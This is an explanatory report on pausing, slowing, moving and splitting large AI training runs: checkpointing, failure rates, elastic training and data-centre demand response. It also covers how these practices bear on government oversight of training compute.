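# Flexible and Interruptible AI Training and Its Effect on Compute Oversight

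## What is a flexible training run, and what is compute oversight meant to see?

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, in a fixed arrangement. A developer trains the model on a large body of data, adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. A training run is the whole computation that produces one model's weights, including every segment between pauses. A run is flexible to the extent that its operator can pause it, slow it, move it or split it between sites without losing the work already done.

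Compute oversight is the attempt by governments and other outside parties to learn who is carrying out large training runs and how much computation those runs use. Some laws already depend on this information, such as the EU's AI Act, which attaches duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Several proposed international agreements on AI would depend on it even more.

### What the chips do

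No single chip could train a large model in a useful time, so developers divide the work among many chips. In the usual arrangement, synchronous training, each chip or small group of chips runs the model on its own portion of the data and calculates how the weights should change to reduce the error. The chips then exchange results and update the weights. The next step begins only when all of them have finished, and the process repeats for weeks or months.

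*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs (the graphics processors that do most AI training), notes that training a model with more than 100 billion parameters can require hundreds of GPUs to work in lockstep for weeks. The largest developers work at a much larger scale. State-of-the-art runs usually last two to four months, and the first cluster of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips was in place by July 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. Because the chips in a run work in lockstep, one failure can leave the rest idle until the operator replaces the failed chip or restarts the job.

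### Compute is a total, power is a rate

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The amount a run uses follows from four quantities:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is easy to confuse with FLOP, the measure of total compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s would then be the car's speed.

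*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper on AI regulation, calculates that an NVIDIA A100 chip running for a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take one A100 about 50,000 years.

Even this assumes that the chip always runs at peak speed, which no chip does in practice. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on the model's own arithmetic. They fall short mostly because they have to wait for data to move through memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the typical range for language models. Interruptions lower utilisation further. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pre-training (the long main phase of a run) in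 its steady state, but an average of 18% over all steps, because the system needs time to warm up after each restart. Multiplying the steady-state figure by the full running time would overstate the compute by about a sixth.

The European Commission (2025) uses the same formula in its guidelines for AI developers. Under these guidelines, if the number of chips changes during a run, developers should apply the formula to each period with a constant number of chips and add up the results. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a language model trained on A100s, contains a real example of this calculation.

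| Phase | Chip-hours | Speed achieved per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 235,000 | 65.5 (21% of peak) | 5.5 × 10²² |
| Long-context training | about 2,000 (implied by the other figures) | 43.7 (14%) | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Mid-context training | 12,000 | 25 (8%) | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Post-training | 4,000 | varied | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Total | | | 5.7 × 10²² |

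Pre-training took about 23 days and used up to 512 chips. Its 235,000 chip-hours average out to roughly 426 chips, so the number in use varied even within the main phase. Chip-hours already account for this variation, so the sum needs no correction.

Compute is a total, so different schedules can add up to the same amount. Running 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, at 40% utilisation, for 90 days performs about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Half as many chips running for 180 days perform the same amount, and so do the original 10,000 if they stand idle for a month partway through their 90 days of work. (If "time" includes the idle month, average utilisation falls to match.) Erben and colleagues also describe a cross-check that uses no hardware data. It multiplies six by the number of active parameters and by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data, neither of which depends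 on the schedule. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, against 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation.

The second equation concerns electricity:

Energy = average power × time

Energy is a total, like compute, and power is the rate at which a site draws energy, like FLOP/s. *Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that modern AI data centres can exceed 100 megawatts. Suppose a site drawing 100 megawatts cuts its power by a quarter for three hours, as a data centre did in a field study cited in *To Defer or To Shift?* (2026). Anyone monitoring the site's power would see a large drop, but its energy use for the day would fall by only 75 megawatt-hours out of 2,400, or about 3%.

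Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could estimate chip-hours from energy use. The estimate would be rough because the conversion depends on the type of chip and how busy it was, and a chip still draws some power while waiting.

### Pausing, slowing, moving and splitting

Pausing means stopping a run and resuming it later from a checkpoint, a saved copy of everything the run needs to continue. The usual reason is broken hardware. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3, which trained on 16,384 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, about one every three hours, and that hardware failures caused 78% of them. Automated recovery still kept effective training time above 90%. At 100,000 GPUs, Erben and colleagues expect a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. Large runs therefore rarely, if ever, proceed without gaps, but they differ in how long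 the gaps last and who chooses them.

Slowing keeps the run going at a lower speed. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) describes how the operator can lower the power limit on each chip or give the job fewer chips. The usual reason is the electricity grid. It may not be able to meet a very large site's full demand at every hour, or the site may be connected sooner if its owner agrees to use less power on request.

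An operator moves a run by copying the checkpoint to another site and resuming there. This is attractive because the run can use chips that would otherwise stand idle, or power that is cheaper in another region or at another hour. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) reports a modelling study of 56 combinations of data-centre locations in eight European countries, in which each extra percentage point of flexible load cut the cost of round-the-clock carbon-free electricity by about €1.29 per megawatt-hour. That result is for flexible load in general, and large training runs may not be very flexible. *Nuclear fusion for AI* (2026) argues that they are much harder to move than ordinary cloud computing because their chips work in parallel at a single data centre.

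The same paper acknowledges that operators can pause and restart a run, but calls this "often undesirable and costly for AI companies". *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* treats checkpoints as natural pause points. Both papers agree that checkpoints make stopping possible, but they differ on whether a company with very expensive chips would often want to stop.

A split run uses chips at several sites at the same time, whereas a run that moves uses one site at a time. Developers split a run when no single site is large enough for it, and they will probably do so more often. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and calculates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, because better chips and algorithms arrive in the meantime. On that trend, leading developers would reach the limit around 2027.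 Further growth in training compute would then have to come from using more chips at once or better ones, and Epoch AI names spreading a run across more clusters as one way to use more chips.

Each of these changes a different part of the compute equation. Pausing or slowing a run makes it take longer. Moving it can change the type of chip, and therefore the peak speed. Splitting it means the number of chips has to be added up across several places.

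### Why overseers look at compute

Training needs data and algorithms as well as compute, but oversight focuses on compute largely because it is physical. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the standard case, which rests on four properties. Compute is detectable, because advanced training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips that are hard to buy or run unnoticed. It is excludable, because suppliers can withhold chips, whereas anyone who obtains an algorithm can copy it. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips, look up their speeds and record how long they run. It is also concentrated, because few companies make the chips or own many of them. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

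Heim and Koessler add that training compute tracks a model's capabilities, though imperfectly, and that a developer can estimate it before the run begins. An outside party such as a cloud provider can also check it without seeing the model. Electricity would be a weaker measure because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out, it has many uses besides AI.

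The case for compute oversight has known limits. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, and some specialised models need little anyway. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute thresholds to serve only as a first filter, followed by closer examination. Heim and colleagues also warn that intrusive monitoring could threaten civil liberties and entrench those already in power.

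*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the objection most directly relevant to flexible training, which is that existing policies assume compute controls are technically feasible without demonstrating it. For example, Heim and colleagues argue that compute is detectable because thousands of chips are concentrated in data centres that draw a great deal of power, but a flexible run may be less concentrated or use power less steadily. How much this matters depends on what the overseer monitors.

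### What an overseer can observe

A check involves an operator, who runs the chips, and a verifier, the outside party that examines what the operator uses them for. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into confirming that the operator accurately declared its uses of large-scale compute and confirming that there were no undeclared large-scale uses. By "large-scale" they mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and they count chips under one owner's control together even when the chips are in different locations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two ways to rule out a large training run on chips whose location the verifier knows. Either the chips are incapable of one, or a large enough share of their chip-hours demonstrably went to something else.

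The evidence for all this comes from four places.

The site itself is the easiest part to observe. Epoch AI tracks the construction and power capacity of AI data centres using satellite images and permit data. In November 2026, it estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Such estimates show how much computing capacity a site has, but not what its chips are being used for.

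A site's power pattern can provide more evidence about that, because the repeated steps of synchronous training make power use rise and fall regularly. A meter on the supply of a building or a rack can record this from outside the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, includes measuring power, heat and network traffic, among other verification methods.

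Baker and colleagues discuss security features inside a chip that could log its activity, and devices on the cables between chips that could intercept the data the chips exchange. Much of this technology does not yet exist in a form that would withstand a determined operator's attempts to defeat it.

Records are the fourth source, and cloud providers already keep many of them for billing. Heim and colleagues note that a provider knows how many chips a customer uses, of what type and when, and how much internet traffic passes through the cluster. Traffic helps distinguish serving from training, because a cluster that serves users needs a constant flow, while one that trains a model usually reads locally stored data. Because providers have this information, *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes them as potential record keepers and verifiers. This source also includes developers'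 own declarations and energy figures. Baker and colleagues would add whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work, which draw on what people know rather than on physical or documentary traces.

These observations differ in what they cover. A satellite image shows one place on one day. A power meter measures the rate of energy use, which a verifier can check for patterns or add up to get total energy. A chip's log covers that chip, and a cloud provider's records cover its own customers. The quantity in the law is the total compute used over the whole run, wherever and whenever the chips did the work. Each kind of observation may therefore depend on the run being continuous, on the run staying in one place, or only on the total.

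## How does a training run survive being stopped?

When a job ends, the chips' memory becomes free for other work, and the state of the run remains only in the checkpoint. The length of the stop makes no difference to the training, because the chips load the same numbers and continue from the same step whether they restart a minute or a month later. With each stop, the operator loses the work done since the last save and the time the chips spend idle. Both losses depend heavily on how the operator saves and restarts.

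### What a checkpoint holds

The optimiser's state takes up more of a checkpoint than the weights do. The optimiser is the procedure that turns measured errors into changes to the weights. The usual one, Adam, keeps two running averages of each weight's recent corrections, and developers generally also keep a more precise copy of the weight. Each of these three numbers takes four bytes and the working copy of the weight takes two, for a total of 14 bytes per weight. The checkpoint also records the run's position in the training data so that the resumed run doesn't skip or repeat any, but this takes very little space.

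Published checkpoint sizes roughly fit this arithmetic. *Diving into 3D Parallelism with Heterogeneous Spot Instance GPUs* (2025) gives 180 GB for a model with 13 billion parameters. MLCommons, an industry body that runs hardware benchmarks, gives 912 GB for 70 billion parameters, 5.29 terabytes (TB) for 405 billion (the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model) and 15 TB for a trillion. Optimiser state accounts for 13.2 TB of the trillion-parameter figure. Slides from OpenSFS (2026), a file-system organisation, put the same benchmark's trillion-parameter checkpoint at 18 TB. The complete state of a run with several hundred billion parameters would fit on one large hard drive.

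### Saving, reloading and repeating

Each GPU holds a piece of this state. To save its piece, the GPU copies it to the memory of its host computer, which sends it over a network to shared storage. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's storage for that run consisted of 7,500 servers that could together write 2 TB per second, so a 5.29 TB checkpoint would take about three seconds to save at that rate. ALCF's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI* reports that the Aurora supercomputer wrote a checkpoint of the same model in under ten seconds.

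Most operators can probably manage with less bandwidth. Lockwood, who works for the storage company VAST Data, analysed more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 production runs and found that a few hundred gigabytes per second was enough even for trillion-parameter models. At 300 GB per second, saving a 15 TB checkpoint takes 50 seconds.

Restarting is slower than saving, because loading the checkpoint is only one of several steps. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives timings for these steps at Meta. Finding replacement chips can take up to five minutes if the whole job goes back to the scheduler, though keeping a few spare machines ready shortens this. The GPUs then have to connect to one another, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. After the software has started and loaded the checkpoint,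 the first training step can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the system is still compiling code and fetching data. Restarting took up to ten minutes in total at the largest scale.

A smaller run can restart more slowly. *From Detection to Recovery* describes a run that trained a 102-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs at a time, where loading took 33 minutes on average. The machines were reading training data as well as the checkpoint, and the storage system delivered only about a fifth of its maximum speed, with many requests queued.

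The run then has to repeat whatever it did after the last save, and only the second pass contributes to the finished model. The 480-GPU run ended abnormally 23 times and lost an average of 0.98 hours of work each time.

### How often to save

Frequent saves reduce the work at risk but take up time themselves. Suppose that a save takes time C, that the run works for time τ between saves, and that failures arrive at random, on average once in every period M. Saving then costs a fraction C/τ of the working time. A failure strikes, on average, halfway between two saves and destroys τ/2 of work, which over the long run costs a fraction τ/(2M). Together:

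Lost fraction = C/τ + τ/(2M)

To find the interval with the smallest loss, set the derivative with respect to τ to zero:

−C/τ² + 1/(2M) = 0, so τ = √(2CM)

At this interval, the two overheads are equal and add up to √(2C/M). Choosing the interval this way is called the Young–Daly rule. Young derived it in 1974 in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* and applied it to an IBM mainframe that had 19.5 errors a week. With a 15-second save, the best interval was 21 minutes.

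Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 405B, for example, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, so the mean time between them (M) was about 3.1 hours.

| Time per save (C) | Best interval (τ) | Time lost to saving and repeated work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 seconds | 19 minutes | 10% |
| 5 seconds | 5.6 minutes | 3% |

If each restart takes time R, restarts take up a further R/M of the run's time, whatever the interval between saves. For ten-minute restarts, that is about 5%. Meta reported more than 90% effective training time, so each save must have held up the GPUs for well under a minute, because one-minute saves alone would have used up the remaining 10%.

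The rule assumes that saves are short compared with the time between failures. *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) tested it in simulations with a five-minute save and a ten-minute restart. The rule worked well when failures came once a day and did not work at all when they came every 15 minutes. Daly's more exact formula corrects for this and shows that the restart time does not affect the best interval.

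Developers still use the simple version of the rule. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives it for the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, whose training run saved every 48 minutes. That interval would be right if, for example, a save took one minute and the run failed every 19 hours. Missing the best interval wastes little time, because the total time lost changes slowly near its minimum. In its main phase, the 480-GPU run had an 18-second save and a failure about every 56 hours, for which the rule gives 45 minutes. It saved every 134 minutes and lost 2.2% of its time instead of about 1.3%.

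### Failure rates in 2025 and 2026

Hardware has become somewhat more reliable since Llama 3. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Llama 3's rate was about 3.8, counting eight GPUs to a server. But the newer job was twice as large, so it still failed about every two and a half hours.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, the system that keeps ByteDance's training jobs running, and reports about 44,000 failures in three months across 778,135 jobs of all sizes. Google's largest runs fail more often than Meta's did. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) mentions hardware interruptions several times an hour in a run that spanned multiple data centres. Even so, all these developers keep their chips in use most of the time.

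| Run | Chips | Share of time spent training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 405B (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | up to 16,384 | over 90% |
| ByteDance model with over 70 billion parameters (Wan and colleagues) | 9,600 | up to 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 (*Gemini 2.5*) | multiple pods of 8,960 | 93.4% |
| Meta's recurring job (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 32,000 | 95–97% |

These percentages are not strictly comparable. Google's is the share of time the chips spent computing, including on the about 4.5% of steps that were repeats or rollbacks engineers ordered while debugging the model.

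### Why an announced pause is cheaper

An operator who knows that a stop is coming can save just before it. The run then loses only the time the save takes, instead of half an interval on average. With Llama 3's failure rate and a one-minute save, the loss is one minute instead of nearly ten. In the 480-GPU run, which saved less often, a save took 18 seconds, whereas an abnormal ending lost about an hour of work. When operators stopped that run themselves, they tended to do so just after a save and lost only three to six minutes, while failures late in an interval lost two to three hours.

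An operator can often restart a run faster after a deliberate stop than after a failure, because the machines are healthy and the job can keep them. Wan and colleagues measured how long jobs took to resume after engineers changed their code. On 16,384 GPUs, sending the whole job back to the scheduler took 768 seconds, while restarting it in place took 65.

Such stops are routine. Llama 3's training also had 47 planned interruptions, for firmware upgrades and changes to settings or data. At ByteDance, manual restarts made up 17% of recorded incidents, and one 1,000-GPU job ran in 28 segments over ten days. ByteRobust delays non-urgent code changes until the next failure, so that one restart serves both purposes. If no failure occurs within a set period, such as 24 hours, it stops the run to apply them.

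Saving therefore accounts for very little of the time lost in a pause of several hours. A run that stopped for three hours once a week and needed 33 minutes to reload would lose about 2% of its time, most of it while the chips sat idle. If it stopped every day, it would lose about 15%. Companies are reluctant to pause more because expensive hardware would go unused than because the model would be at risk.

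### Saving without stopping the chips

In the simplest setup, every GPU waits until the whole checkpoint has reached storage. With asynchronous checkpointing, the GPUs wait only for the copy into their host computers' memory, and training resumes while the hosts write it to storage. The C in the Young–Daly rule is then only the short time that training stops. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that NVIDIA used asynchronous saves to train a 56-billion-parameter model on 6,144 GPUs. Better fault handling also made failures in NVIDIA's cluster 3.3 times rarer. By the Young–Daly rule, that improvement alone would cut the time lost to saves and repeated work by 45%.

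In-memory checkpointing normally lets a training run recover without reading from storage. Each machine keeps a recent copy of its state in memory and places a second copy on another machine, where a replacement can fetch it. *Gemini* (2023) describes a similar method for Google's first Gemini models, in which the system recovered directly from an intact copy of the model elsewhere in the cluster. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that 97% of running time was useful for that generation.

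ByteRobust sends its backup copies when the network would otherwise be idle. It stores them outside the group of machines that works most closely with the one being backed up, because it sometimes removes a whole group at once when it cannot tell which member is faulty. Wan and colleagues tested this with a 256-billion-parameter model on 16,384 GPUs, saving after every step. The standard blocking method paused training for 13 seconds per save and reduced its speed to 43% of normal, while ByteRobust paused it for 0.02 seconds and kept 99% of the speed. When every step is saved, a failure loses roughly one step of work, plus the time to restart.

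Copies in memory are lost if the whole site loses power, so an operator who plans to switch everything off still needs a copy on disk. Meta's newest system uses both. It writes to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every half hour, and a failed machine normally fetches the current state from a healthy one.

### Continuing on fewer chips

At very large scale, faster saves no longer solve the problem, because restarting takes up most of the lost time. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. If every failure stops all the GPUs for ten minutes, only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44%, remain for training.

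Their remedy is elastic training, in which a run continues on the chips it still has. In their full-scale test, 98,304 GPUs formed 12 groups of 8,192, each holding a complete copy of the model and working on its own share of the data. If a GPU fails, only its group drops out, and the other 11 continue. The missing group later rejoins by copying the current state from one of them. It contributes nothing to the step in which it rejoins, but it receives the update the others compute, so all 12 groups hold identical weights again when the step ends.

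With this method, the paper puts effective training time at 80%. The figure assumes that each failure stops the whole run for three minutes and leaves it with 11 of 12 groups for another seven:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The paper prints the fraction as 11/18, which would give 68%. The calculation is based on one short test in which the researchers disabled a single group. The run stalled for about three minutes when the group dropped out and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined, nearly five minutes in total. The three-minute figure appears to rely on two fixes that the researchers had not yet retested at full scale. Using the measured stalls, the calculation would give about 71%.

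The calculated benefit of elastic training also depends heavily on the estimate of 18 minutes between failures. At the failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a 100,000-GPU run would fail about every 50 minutes. Ordinary restarts would then leave about 80% of the time for training, and the elastic method would leave more than 90%. Elastic training is better in every case, but few companies have been able to observe the failure rate of a run this size.

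Google's evidence comes from a complete production run, the training of Gemini 2.5. When part of the cluster failed, the system dropped the affected chips and lost tens of seconds, instead of the ten minutes or more it would have lost waiting for replacements. It then ran at about 97% of full speed until the chips returned. These adjustments accounted for about half of the time the run did not spend computing, and rare cases in which they failed accounted for the other half.

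A run that shrinks and grows processes a varying amount of data per step, which could harm the model. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 256 GPUs with models that use three billion parameters at a time. They removed up to three groups at once, for up to 4,000 of the 11,000 steps. Progress fluctuated more in the short term, but the finished models were no worse. The researchers acknowledge that these results may not hold for models hundreds of times larger, although developers routinely extrapolate in this way.

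*Leto* (2026) describes another system that resumes on surviving hardware. It needs a checkpoint only for failures that destroy part of the state, so it can save less often. If three-quarters of failures leave the state intact, the effective M is four times as long and the best interval between checkpoints doubles. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) goes further and relaxes the requirement that all groups move in step.

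An operator could use the same mechanism to shrink a run on purpose. Dropping one group of 8,192 GPUs, each rated at 700 watts, would free nearly six megawatts while the other 11 groups kept training.

### Training on borrowed chips

Cloud companies sell spare capacity, known as preemptible machines, at a discount on condition that they can take it back. They usually give about two minutes' warning, according to *LiveR* (2026). That is enough for a fast save, but sending a large checkpoint to cloud storage may take longer. *Diving into 3D Parallelism with Heterogeneous Spot Instance GPUs* notes that the links between training machines are typically ten times as fast as their links to storage. The paper's system therefore rebuilds the run from data on the remaining machines and fetches only the missing pieces from storage.

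Varuna (2022), Bamboo (2023) and Oobleck (2023) were early systems for training in these conditions. According to Wan and colleagues, Bamboo has machines duplicate part of one another's work so that training can continue when one disappears, while Oobleck prepares layouts in advance for different numbers of machines and switches between them. A later system, Parcae, rearranges the job before an expected preemption. Each has drawbacks for the largest models. Bamboo's duplicated work slows the run even when nothing goes wrong, and Wan and colleagues add that all three support only some of the ways developers divide a model among chips.

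Newer systems aim to remove these limits. *ElasWave* (2025) describes a system that treats preemption, failures and slow machines as the same kind of event, and recovers from snapshots it takes in memory at every step. But these methods are not yet standard practice. According to *LiveR*, most production jobs still stop completely and restart when their number of chips changes, and the minutes lost often cancel out the discount. The big developers built their elastic systems to survive failures on their own hardware, and use them to take advantage of cheap capacity only secondarily, if at all.

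### Which kinds of work tolerate interruption best

Pretraining can survive almost any number of stops, but each one wastes a lot of compute because a full restart idles every chip. Idling 98,304 GPUs for ten minutes wastes about 16,400 GPU-hours, as much as 680 GPUs use in a day. Operators therefore have good reason to make pauses in pretraining few and long, or to continue the run on fewer chips instead of stopping it.

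Part of reinforcement learning is easier to interrupt. In this later stage of training, the model attempts many tasks, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Some machines generate the attempts, called rollouts, while others update the weights. A rollout machine needs only a copy of the weights and holds no optimiser state, so if it goes offline, the run loses only the attempts in progress.

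*TensorHub* (2026) describes a ByteDance production system that adds rollout machines on preemptible GPUs when work is piling up and spare chips are available. When another job needs the chips, the system kills the rollouts immediately and without warning. The machines that update the weights carry the same kind of state as a pretraining run, so they stay on stable GPUs.

Batches of small experiments probably tolerate interruption best. Each experiment uses few chips and has a small checkpoint (105 GB for an eight-billion-parameter model, by MLCommons's figures), and stopping one does not delay the others. An operator can also postpone experiments that have not started without losing any work. This is an inference from how the jobs are built, not the result of a direct comparison, but the trial in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* is consistent with it. On a cluster of 96 GPUs running a mix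 of fine-tuning, multimodal training and batch jobs, the control software slowed or delayed low-priority work in response to grid requests for a power reduction, while high-priority jobs kept nearly their full speed. None of those jobs resembled a frontier pretraining run, in which thousands of chips would have to slow down together.

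## How far do AI data centres cut power on request, and does it pay?

In demand response, an electricity user changes its consumption when the grid operator asks. Factories have done this for decades, and AI data centres are starting to. In field trials, small clusters running a mixture of jobs have cut their power by a quarter or more for several hours. Production records suggest that a real fleet could offer only a much smaller cut without interrupting important work. Idling a chip also costs operators far more than they save on electricity, so they mostly offer these cuts, known as curtailment, in exchange for another benefit, usually an earlier connection to the grid.

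### From request to cut

A request specifies how much power to shed, when to start, how long to hold the reduction and how quickly to ramp down and back up. In the London trial in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, some requests came with several minutes' notice and others with none. Control software at the site then chooses which jobs get less power.

The software chooses which jobs to slow mainly by priority. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) sorts jobs into four tiers by how much average speed each may lose over three to six hours. Flex 0 jobs may lose none, while Flex 1, 2 and 3 jobs may lose up to 10%, 25% and 50% respectively. The software can slow all the flexible jobs in proportion to their limits, or slow the most flexible ones as much as possible and leave the rest alone.

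The mildest action is to lower the power limit on each chip. The chip then reduces its voltage and clock speed almost at once, and little work is lost if the reduction is small. Colangelo and colleagues found that deeper caps slowed jobs more sharply, and that pre-training lost more speed than fine-tuning or serving did at mid-range caps. Pausing a job frees more power but stops its progress. Shrinking it to fewer GPUs is between capping and pausing in both respects. A training job has to save a checkpoint before it is paused or shrunk.

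When the request ends, the jobs have to resume gradually. If they all resumed at full power and began catching up, the site could draw more power than it did before the request and create a new peak. The utilities in the Phoenix trial therefore required the cluster to ramp up over 15 minutes and keep its power draw below the earlier level.

The postponed work still has to be done, so a cut mostly moves energy use to a later hour, and it can increase the total. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026), a study of production records, reports that each job loses half an hour of work on average in a four-hour cut, and that catching up uses 12.5% more energy than the cut saved. That figure assumes that jobs save checkpoints hourly and not just before the stop. A save just before the stop would avoid most of the extra energy use.

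### Cutting grid demand while the chips keep working

A site can also draw less from the grid by switching to batteries or its own generators. The utility gets the same relief, but a training run on battery power continues at full speed, while a paused or capped run takes longer to finish.

Claims about flexible data centres often combine moving or delaying computing work with switching to on-site power. *Data Centre Flex 101* (2026), from the British clean-energy trade body REA, says modern data centres can readily flex around 50% of their load, and the options it lists include generators and batteries as well as moving or delaying work. *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention* (October 2026), from the think tank Ember, treats the two separately and says on-site generation and storage offer more potential than moving work to another time or place. A company that announces a high percentage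 may therefore not be changing its computing at all.

### The Phoenix trial

The best-documented trial of cutting a data centre's power use by adjusting only its computing work took place in May 2025 at an Oracle site in Phoenix, Arizona. Emerald AI ran the control software it sells on a cluster of 256 NVIDIA A100 GPUs, with no batteries or hardware changes. The paper reporting the trial has 15 authors, ten of whom work for Emerald AI. The others work for NVIDIA, the local utility Salt River Project and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry.

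The researchers prepared four mixtures of jobs, each of which filled the cluster. This table shows how many GPUs ran jobs in each tier.

| Mixture | No slowdown | Up to 10% | Up to 25% | Up to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% training, 20% serving | 48 | 0 | 48 | 160 |
| Half training, half serving (A) | 112 | 0 | 32 | 112 |
| Half training, half serving (B) | 0 | 48 | 80 | 128 |
| 90% training, 10% serving | 32 | 0 | 64 | 160 |

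All the pre-training jobs were in the most flexible tier, so they could lose up to half their speed. Fine-tuning jobs could lose a quarter or a half. The software did not slow serving jobs in three of the mixtures, but it could in mixture B.

Two of the tests coincided with real peaks in local electricity demand, on 1 and 3 May. Each time, the cluster had to ramp down over 15 minutes to 25% below its average power, stay there for three hours and ramp back up over 15 minutes. On 1 May the software paused some jobs and gave others fewer GPUs. On 3 May it combined pauses with power caps. Emerald AI also replayed a Californian grid emergency from August 2020, cutting power by 15% and then by a further 10%. Across the whole trial, it ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs. The cluster met its power target in every experiment, and no job slowed by more than its tier allowed.

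That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the tiers allowed the four mixtures to lose between 25% and 38% of their total output, averaged over all 256 GPUs. A 25% power cut would have stayed within those limits even if output had fallen in proportion to power. The trial is therefore good evidence that software can control a cluster's power precisely, but weaker evidence about how much output a cluster loses when it cuts its power by a quarter.

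The trial was also small. Each A100 in the cluster is rated at about 400 watts, so the GPUs together drew at most about 100 kilowatts, and the cut was about 25 kilowatts. The researchers measured power only at the GPUs, leaving out cooling and the rest of the building. The largest pre-training job involved a 13-billion-parameter model on no more than 64 GPUs. The software also had a profile of each job's power and speed from earlier tests, which made the task easier.

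### Later and larger trials

In Emerald AI's later trial in London, the software had no advance information about when jobs would start or finish. The cluster had 96 newer GPUs and drew 130 kilowatts. Over five days, EPRI and the British grid company National Grid sent 22 requests with more than 200 power targets, and the cluster met every target.

The cluster responded fast enough for emergencies. In a replay of a 2019 lightning strike that knocked out generation, it cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other tests, it cut power by 40% in about a minute. It also held reductions of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours.

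The same paper describes a test that moved serving work between two clusters of 80 GPUs each, one in Virginia and one in Illinois. When the software capped the power of the Virginia GPUs for three hours, about 10% of the requests from simulated users went to Illinois instead. Users of the Virginia cluster waited about 30 milliseconds longer for a reply to begin. Serving is much easier to move at short notice than a training run because another site can already hold a copy of the model.

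In October 2025, NVIDIA, Emerald AI and their partners announced a 96-megawatt flexible data centre in Manassas, Virginia, about 740 times the size of the London cluster. S&P Global (2025) reported that it would open in the first half of 2026, but by September 2026 Emerald AI's chief executive, Sivaram, expected it to start later that year (*Data centers can be good citizens*, 2026). He says the site will prove that a data centre can be a precisely controllable load. He also cites Google's demand-response portfolio of roughly a gigawatt, far larger than any of these trials, but that figure does not show how much of the reduction comes from AI chips or from training.

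### What production records show

A trial shows what software can do with jobs that researchers have already labelled as flexible. In a September 2026 study, Li examined how many such jobs a working fleet contains, using records published by Alibaba of 155,410 GPUs in 17 clusters over 185 days. The records give each job's type and priority and how busy its GPUs were, but not how much power they drew. Li therefore estimated the power from utilisation, repeating the calculation 300 times with different assumptions. The median estimate for the whole facility, including cooling, averaged 55.8 megawatts.

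Li counts only low-priority jobs as immediately available, because Alibaba's scheduler can already interrupt them. These accounted for 20.4% of workload power, meaning the power that GPUs use for the jobs assigned to them. Stopping them would not free all of it, because an idle GPU still draws power. About 59% would disappear:

20.4% × 59% ≈ 12.1% of workload power

Workload power was only about 53% of the facility's total. Host computers, cooling, electrical losses and unassigned GPUs accounted for the rest, and Li assumes that their consumption would not fall:

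12.1% × 53% ≈ 6.4% of facility power

Li's unrounded figure is 6.35%, or an average of 3.55 megawatts.

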